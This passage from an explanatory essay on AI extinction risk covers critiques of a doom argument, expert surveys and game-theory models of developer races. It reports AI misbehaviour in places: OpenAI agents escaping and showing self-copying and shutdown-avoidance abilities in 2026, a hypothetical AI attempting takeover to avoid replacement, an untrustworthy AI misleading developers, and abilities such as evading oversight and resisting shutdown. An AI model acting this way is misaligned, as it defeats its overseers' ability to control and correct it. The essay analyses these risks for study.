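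A commenter under MIRI's *The Problem* estimates that three years of work with near-human AI would cut a person's estimate of the chance of a takeover by about two thirds, for example from 90% to 30%. Bensinger doesn't think gradual progress meaningfully improves the odds, and compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also doubts that anyone should count on progress being gradual. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who probably did more than any other researcher to popularise the idea of a gradual rise, gave a 30% chance to a sudden one. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he has since lost it.

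MacAskill still takes the danger seriously. He puts the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and wants people to try many technical and political measures together, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Bensinger at first thought MacAskill was calling on governments to let the race continue, then apologised in case he had misread him. Collier says she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptable chance of killing everyone. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on controlling misaligned AI, calls the first two parts of the book the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but he too isn't persuaded of the book's thesis. MacAskill, Collier and Shlegeris object mainly to the book's certainty.

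### Whether anyone would act on a warning

Intermediate AI systems might do something alarming enough to make people stop building more powerful ones. *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that has only a 10% chance of taking over but might try anyway, because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. People would probably stop the attempt and learn what the AI had wanted, but a later AI with a 95% chance of taking over would still be in a new situation.

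Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would understand the warnings. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* they discuss OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Its carbon-fibre submersible carried sensors to detect damage to the hull. After a loud bang on a dive in July 2022, the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

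The example shows that measuring something doesn't help people who don't know which readings are dangerous. But OceanGate had also received warnings it could understand. In 2018 its director of marine operations said the design was unsafe, and the company fired him. Two months later, outside experts wrote to warn the company. So the disaster is at least as good an example of managers ignoring warnings, a problem that better science wouldn't have fixed.

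Another page of the supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, gives reasons to expect a poor response even to a disaster. The disaster would probably come from a fairly weak AI, so companies could blame misuse or say that a smarter model would have avoided the mistake. The COVID pandemic didn't lead to a worldwide ban on making viruses more dangerous in labs, although researchers were still debating whether a lab leak had caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, so the warnings may never seem as serious as the danger.

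In August 2025 they described the response to warnings so far as a collective shrug. The response in 2026 was better, though not by enough to refute them. OpenAI paused training twice, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. But OpenAI's leaders had missed the significance of the signs in May, and agents escaped again after the July attack. Collier expects chances to learn like these, but OpenAI only partly used them.

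### Asking AI for help

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. If millions of AI workers can speed up research that makes AI more capable, some of them could work on making it safe. In the calculation above, their help could shorten repairs and raise the share of failures that developers catch.

Bensinger expects this to achieve almost nothing if companies race ahead. He says researchers today mostly patch misbehaviour by trial and error without understanding its causes. He thinks an AI clever enough to find those causes would probably also notice that its own goals differ from what people want.

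A system could be excellent at running experiments on other models without having long-term plans of its own, and people could check some of its results by repeating them. Checking is harder when the result is an argument that a method will keep working on a superintelligence, because nobody can test that claim. An untrustworthy system could do the most damage there, by giving its developers a mistaken reason to continue.

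MacAskill adds that people might gain time through control measures, or through deals with misaligned AIs that aren't yet strong enough to be sure of winning. A cautious AI might prefer a modest guaranteed reward to a gamble on taking over. Bensinger replies that leaving people in charge could be the greater gamble for the AI, because they might build another AI that is less cautious. He is right that caution alone doesn't guarantee peace, but deals could still be useful, and his point gives people a reason to be predictable and keep their promises.

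MacAskill says he still sees no case for confidence that all this work, including work aided by near-AGI systems, would be insufficient. Bensinger reasonably asks in return what result would convince the optimists that AI help wasn't solving alignment, and how long governments would then have to react.

### What today's systems can do, and what narrower ones could

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

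The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents have since shown some of the abilities on that list, but this doesn't overturn the judgement, because the agents had no way to keep running without people and no known plan to get one.

Severe harm doesn't require most of those abilities. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a malicious expert could use a model with strong biological skills to develop a weapon, even if the model were mediocre at everything else. Large cyberattacks don't require AGI either. In these cases a person supplies the goal, so the argument doesn't need premise 3. The person can also supply the money, laboratory and physical labor that a rogue AI would have to find for itself.

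These dangers are a good reason to do safety work, even for someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy. They are weaker evidence for the plain argument, because people usually survive such disasters and can respond to them. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his *Book Review* that humanity can probably "muddle through" whatever AI does short of superintelligence. He may be too optimistic about an engineered pandemic, but the attackers would be human, and they too would need food, sleep and somewhere to hide.

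## What surveys of experts show

Nobody can measure how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so both sides cite what experts think. People worried about AI often say the typical AI researcher gives human extinction a 5% chance. Sceptics answer that only 3% of AI researchers name extinction as their main worry. Both figures come from surveys of thousands of researchers, and they are compatible.

### Two large surveys

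The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. All of them had published the year before at one of six leading AI research venues, and about 15% of the people contacted took part. Nearly all respondents answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, and one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

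| Event | People asked | Median answer | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming someone builds such AI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

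The median estimate for the chance of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the question in the first row. Because the mean is more alarming than the median, people can quote whichever suits their argument.

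O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories and put 3.4% of them under existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

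### How both results can be true

Suppose 25 researchers answer both questions.

| Researchers | Chance each gives to extinction | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 5 | 5% | Job losses |
| 8 | 20% | Criminals using AI |
| 1 | 80% | Losing control of AI |
| 1 | 90% | Extinction |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5% and the mean is 14.6%. Ten of the 25 respondents put it at 10% or more, but only one names extinction as their greatest worry. A researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

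The AI Impacts survey found the same pattern when 1,345 of its respondents rated how much concern various dangers deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

The 3.4% also leaves out some closely related answers. UCL put 4.0% under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified safety fears and 1.0% under disempowerment. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most 12%, since one answer could go into up to three categories. With about fifty categories, every share was small. Only 4.0% named privacy, for example, which doesn't mean that AI researchers dismiss it.

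O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the figures that researchers tend to see AI as the "normal technology" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A question about someone's single greatest worry can't support such a broad conclusion, but the answers do raise a doubt about the 5%. A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a researcher who ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction first. So either most researchers don't rank worries that way, or many of them give a number when surveyed and then don't think about it again.

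Both surveys found that researchers are mostly optimistic. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### Who answered

UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started, 5,318 finished and 4,260 ended up in the analysis. Grace prefers to count only the people in the analysis, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* she compares UCL's 4% response rate with her own survey's 15%.

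Even at a 15% response rate, most people didn't answer, and those who did may have been unusually worried. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the median answer of 5%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team offered $50 for taking part, which should attract people whatever their views. About 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

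That last comparison is her best evidence, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey to campaign about it. Her team also used public information to compare samples of people who did and didn't respond. Researchers in industry and those with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to answer. This fits what Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected, which is that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she did. But seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

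The survey results don't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. Even if all of them gave extinction no chance, about 1,570 published AI researchers still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, but it doesn't establish what the typical researcher believes.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but it had not released them by June 2026. The UCL answers are also from 2024, so neither survey reflects the incidents of 2026 or the recent acceleration in AI progress.

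### Complaints about the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the AI Impacts questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of them are written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objects especially to questions in which respondents must assume somebody will build a machine better than humans at every task. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

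He is right about the question on long-run effects, where 5% is the probability if such a machine exists. A person who doubts that anyone will build one should give a lower overall probability. But the three questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and their medians were 5% or higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in Grace's survey and regretted it. He complains that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. This is the missing-steps objection applied to a survey, and it is a good reason not to treat the answers as risk analysis. Respondents didn't have to give reasons, so a 5% estimate based on months of thought counts the same as one based on ten seconds. Grace replies that it is still worth knowing whether most researchers think the danger is real, and that her survey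 needn't be the only one.

Critics also point out that AI Impacts has received funding from groups that want existential risk to get more attention, including Open Philanthropy. Grace replies that much of the money she raised specifically for the survey was for paying respondents, which reduces bias. The funding is a reason to check the questions carefully, but it doesn't by itself show that the answers are wrong.

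### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asked some researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked other researchers about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

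Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. People asked about occupations had to think about surgeons and truck drivers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, before giving their forecast. Thinking about these hard cases may have made complete automation seem further off. People asked about tasks were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while those asked about occupations were not.

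Researchers' forecasts of when machines would master every task depended on how the question was asked. Those who gave the chance of this happening within a fixed number of years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those who gave the year in which the chance would reach 50% put it only 17 years away.

Answers about extinction may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2022, researchers gave one group of college graduates examples of rare events, such as the roughly 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to give the risk from AI as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those from people asked in the usual way.

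Grace doubts that the 5% reflects a belief in some tiny probability. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. She also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher numbers. If the 5% were only a slip, careful thought should have lowered it. These are reasonable answers, but they support a range from a few per cent to perhaps 20%, not an exact figure.

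### What researchers think of the individual steps

Some surveys ask about particular steps of the argument, so they show which ones researchers reject. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In their own UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The surveys had different samples, and the UCL survey didn't define AGI, but the results are consistent if many researchers expect AGI to need a new design. Many researchers therefore share Newport's doubt that larger LLMs will be enough, but there is less support for his treatment of superintelligence as a fairy tale.

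AI Impacts also surveyed researchers about the step that Newport calls a sleight of hand. The median respondent gave about an even chance that one version of the argument is broadly correct, in which AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level. Researchers seem to find a feedback loop plausible without expecting superintelligence to follow immediately.

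Respondents to the survey read a summary of a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may carry out a request exactly as worded and still not do what people wanted. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems. They also judged how likely some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, "take actions to attain power".

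In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning to find out what separates worried researchers from the rest. Their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

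Many of the experts surveyed didn't know the main arguments. Only 21% said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) Among those who knew the idea, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research.

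Field's data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings, and their views barely changed. About 10% of the people he contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that funded his study.

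Still, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought that others overstate those risks.

### Asking people who already worry

In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Most of them were leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. People who think the danger is tiny rarely make a career of working on it, so this group was bound to give high numbers, and the survey is a poor guide to wider opinion.

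The 59 could still be right despite how they were selected, and they have probably spent more time on the arguments than almost anyone else. But the 25% covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% and most of the danger in disempowerment, which they said might not even make the future bad. The group leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while nearly three quarters wanted more effort to stop *people* from using AI to seize power.

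*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists famous people's p(doom) figures, which range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton's figure is 10% to 20%, and that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is 10% to 25%. These figures are hard to compare because the people on the list weren't answering the same question. Paul Christiano's 46%, for example, is his 2023 estimate of the probability that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. At the same time, he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%.

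Some of the people who gave these figures also assumed that nobody would intervene, while others allowed for laws and safety research that might succeed. Two people with the same beliefs about the technology could therefore give very different numbers. Whoever compiles such a list also chooses who goes on it, so an average of the figures would reflect those choices more than the facts about AI.

### Slow progress, rapid progress

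Questions about risk are better when they specify the event, the date and the conditions. The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel took this approach between 19 May and 10 June 2026, when they asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers.

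| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median experts' answers. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress the remaining 75% would get an overall risk of 4% by 2100.

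An expert's overall p(doom) can be low because they doubt that powerful AI will come soon (premise 2) or because they doubt that it would be so dangerous (premises 3 and 4), and the figure alone doesn't distinguish between these. The experts expected more danger from rapid progress mainly because society would have less time to adapt. The fivefold difference doesn't mean that a deliberate slowdown would cut the risk to a fifth, since a world where AI proves hard to improve differs in other ways from one where governments hold it back.

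The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters think AI could do serious harm, but they usually give much lower odds of extinction than experts do. They doubt that a disaster would grow until it killed nearly everyone, which is also where they disagreed with Carlsmith.

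### Why discussion changed few minds

If these disagreements came from ignorance, people should agree more after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, and could earn rewards for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

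Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't met the arguments before, and that a few months wasn't enough when they had a dozen other subjects to discuss. So the institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with a smaller group of 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and meeting in pairs for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

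The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but half of those who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Rosenberg and colleagues looked at several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding wasn't a good one, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the worried group gave 88%. This suggests that the dispute isn't only about whether superhuman AI is possible.

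They then looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change people's minds. A forecast has to equal the average of what it would become under each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If x is the chance that the answer is yes, then

risk now = x × (risk if yes) + (1 − x) × (risk if no)

In the report's example of a useful crux, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would raise the sceptic's risk estimate to 3.37% and a no would lower it to 0.41%, which average to 1% when weighted by their probabilities. For a yes to raise the estimate to 20%, the sceptic would have to think a yes had less than a 5% chance.

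The question expected to do most to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. OpenAI's agents showed some of these abilities in July 2026. That should shift the sceptics' views a little, because they had said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

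The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected it in 2450.

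This reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, which the worried group was more willing to rely on. New facts about AI can't easily settle a disagreement about how much weight to give different kinds of evidence.

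The institute had chosen these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so others might be easier to persuade. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event of about an hour. Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Kestin raised objections. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and their median estimate was already around 50% before the talk. The results suggest that newcomers move quickly towards whatever case they hear first, which is a reason to be careful with surveys of people who have heard only one case.

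### An event without precedent

People trust weather forecasters because their forecasts can be checked. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, we can count how often it rained. We can't do this for human extinction, and even waiting until 2100 would hardly help. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then, and the AI experts gave it 97%. Survival is therefore only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate as on the experts', so it would be only slight evidence that the superforecasters had been right.

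A substitute is to check which group has done better on questions that are already settled. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 such questions from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

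That is a reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to trust them about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters didn't have systematically different views on long-term risks. The dispute is mostly about what happens after AI becomes powerful, and none of the settled questions covered that.

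Surveying more researchers reduces the effect of their unrelated errors, but not of the errors they share. If 1,321 researchers each make an unrelated error of about 25 percentage points, the error in their average is about 25/√1321, or 0.7 points. They may share errors because people who build AI for a living are reluctant to think that their work is dangerous, because those most afraid of it have chosen other careers, or because they have all absorbed the same science fiction.

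Surveys are still good evidence about what experts believe. They show that concern about extinction extends beyond a few campaigners, though most researchers don't expect it to happen. The researchers surveyed also agree more about what to do than about how likely extinction is. Of those AI Impacts asked, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

Even some of the sceptics in the 2023 project called their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Whether such a risk justifies halting an industry or only spending more on research depends on how much risk people should accept, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

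## How competition between developers can raise the risk

Developers who agree that rushing is dangerous may still rush. Suppose two companies are a few weeks apart, and the leader spends an extra three months testing its model. The tests make everyone slightly safer, including the rival's staff, but only the leader falls behind by running them. If the rival skips the tests and causes a disaster, the careful company suffers too. Each company therefore has a reason to test less than both would like. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this pressure a risk amplifier because it makes other dangers more likely rather than being a separate danger.

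This is the mechanism behind premise 5 of the plain argument. How strong it is depends on what developers stand to gain and lose.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers can each be careful or race. Each values winning at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 95% if both are careful, 85% if one races, and 80% if both race. A developer that races against a careful one wins. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

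Coming second could be worth little, if the winner takes the whole market or dominates the loser's country, or a fair amount, if the winner shares the benefits. If second place is worth 0.3 and both developers are careful, each can expect 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 0.6175. The table gives the other results.

| What they do | Chance of catastrophe | If losing is worth 0.3 | If losing is worth 0.8 |
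|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5% | 0.6175 each | 0.855 each |
| One races | 15% | Racer 0.85, other 0.255 | Racer 0.85, other 0.68 |
| Both race | 20% | 0.52 each | 0.72 each |

If losing is worth 0.3, racing is better whatever the other developer does. It yields 0.85 instead of 0.6175 against a careful rival, and 0.52 instead of 0.255 against a racing one. So both race and get 0.52, although each would get 0.6175 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other.

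If losing is worth 0.8, a developer whose rival is careful gets 0.855 by being careful and 0.85 by racing, so it has no reason to break an agreement to be careful if it trusts its rival to keep it. But if it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because it gets 0.72 by racing and 0.68 by being careful. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

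The technology is equally dangerous in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The two cases differ only in how much worse it is to lose than to win, but this affects what could stop the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by breaking a promise even if it is certain that the other will keep theirs, so somebody has to punish cheating or share out the prize. In the stag hunt, the developers mainly need good evidence about each other.

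Developers may need a lot of trust in each other before they choose to be careful. When losing is worth 0.8, being careful gains a developer 0.005 if its rival is careful too, but loses it 0.04 if the rival races. Being careful is therefore better only if the developer is at least 89% sure that its rival will be careful. If losing is worth 0.85, being 38% sure is enough. If losing is worth more than about 0.89, being careful is better whatever the rival does, and if it is worth less than about 0.79, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A fairly small change in how the winner treats the loser can therefore greatly change how much trust developers need.

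### Hostility, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team picks a level of safety s anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of choosing between only two options. Each team also has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, and that AI is safe with probability s. When µ is high, skill matters much more than taking risks.

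The model also includes a team's "enmity" towards its rivals, e. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e. If a losing team values the winner's safe AI at 0.3, its enmity is therefore 0.7. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the cost balance when

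s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. So teams are less careful when they dislike each other more. They are also less careful when there are more of them, because a team that would probably lose anyway has less to lose by gambling.

With µ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
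|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Two teams that know they are almost level can see that a tiny cut in safety could decide the race, so both keep cutting. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether a small cut would make any difference. When all capabilities are public, the winner's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average lead is a third, so the winner's AI is safe only a third of the time.

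There are exceptions. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer if they know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

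The direction of each effect is more useful than the percentages, which shouldn't be read as forecasts because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and favouring research in which taking risks brings little advantage. They also thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish their systems' test scores, so they have probably moved towards the cases with more information, which are more dangerous in the model.

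### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

It seems natural to think that a sufficiently terrible disaster would frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. His model has two players who are already racing and must decide whether to deploy AGI first. V is the value of the prize, S the share that goes to the second player, I the cost of deploying, and π the chance that the AGI is safe. A catastrophe costs each player D. The expected results are

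first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the second player gets nothing, deploying costs 1, a catastrophe costs 100 and the prize is worth 10. A player that deploys expects 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, while one that waits while its rival deploys expects −20. So it deploys, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 1.25 to 26.25. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 instead, the region runs from 1.25 to about 251, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss.

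Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect the peace to continue, so the prospect of a worse war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In the race he describes, waiting doesn't keep the peace because the rival deploys anyway.

His conclusion depends on that assumption, because waiting is worth −20 only if the rival deploys an equally unsafe system. If waiting gave the rival time to raise the chance of safety to 90%, it would be worth −10, which is better than the −13 from deploying. The size of the disaster would then matter again. With a cost of 1,000, deploying would be worth −193 and waiting −100. So a large shared disaster can deter a developer, but only if the developer believes that waiting makes the outcome safer.

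Each developer may believe that its own AGI is safer than its rival's. If a player thinks its own has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects a payoff of −30 from waiting, so it would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the disaster. If every developer thinks it is the safer one, they will all hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

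Tan proposes changing the rewards. A developer could have to post a large deposit and forfeit it if it deployed without a safety certificate. In the model, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that for a global disaster. A smaller deposit would still help. Another option is to share the prize. With a catastrophe cost of 100, the second player would need about 49% of the prize to remove the incentive to deploy too early. A developer expecting to win would be reluctant to accept such a nearly equal split.

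### How dangerous racing has to be

Tan starts after the race has begun. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, examine an earlier decision, when two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

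(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 60, or 18. If the shared danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, both will accelerate. If it lowers each payoff by 25, neither country has a reason to change course on its own, whether both are careful or both are accelerating. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a stag hunt.

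This result is compatible with Tan's claim that the size of the disaster doesn't matter, though the two seem to conflict. In the RAND model, a country whose rival has already accelerated suffers c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its decision, just as D doesn't in Tan's model. The danger can deter a country only while its rival is still being careful, which is a good reason to seek an agreement before a race starts.

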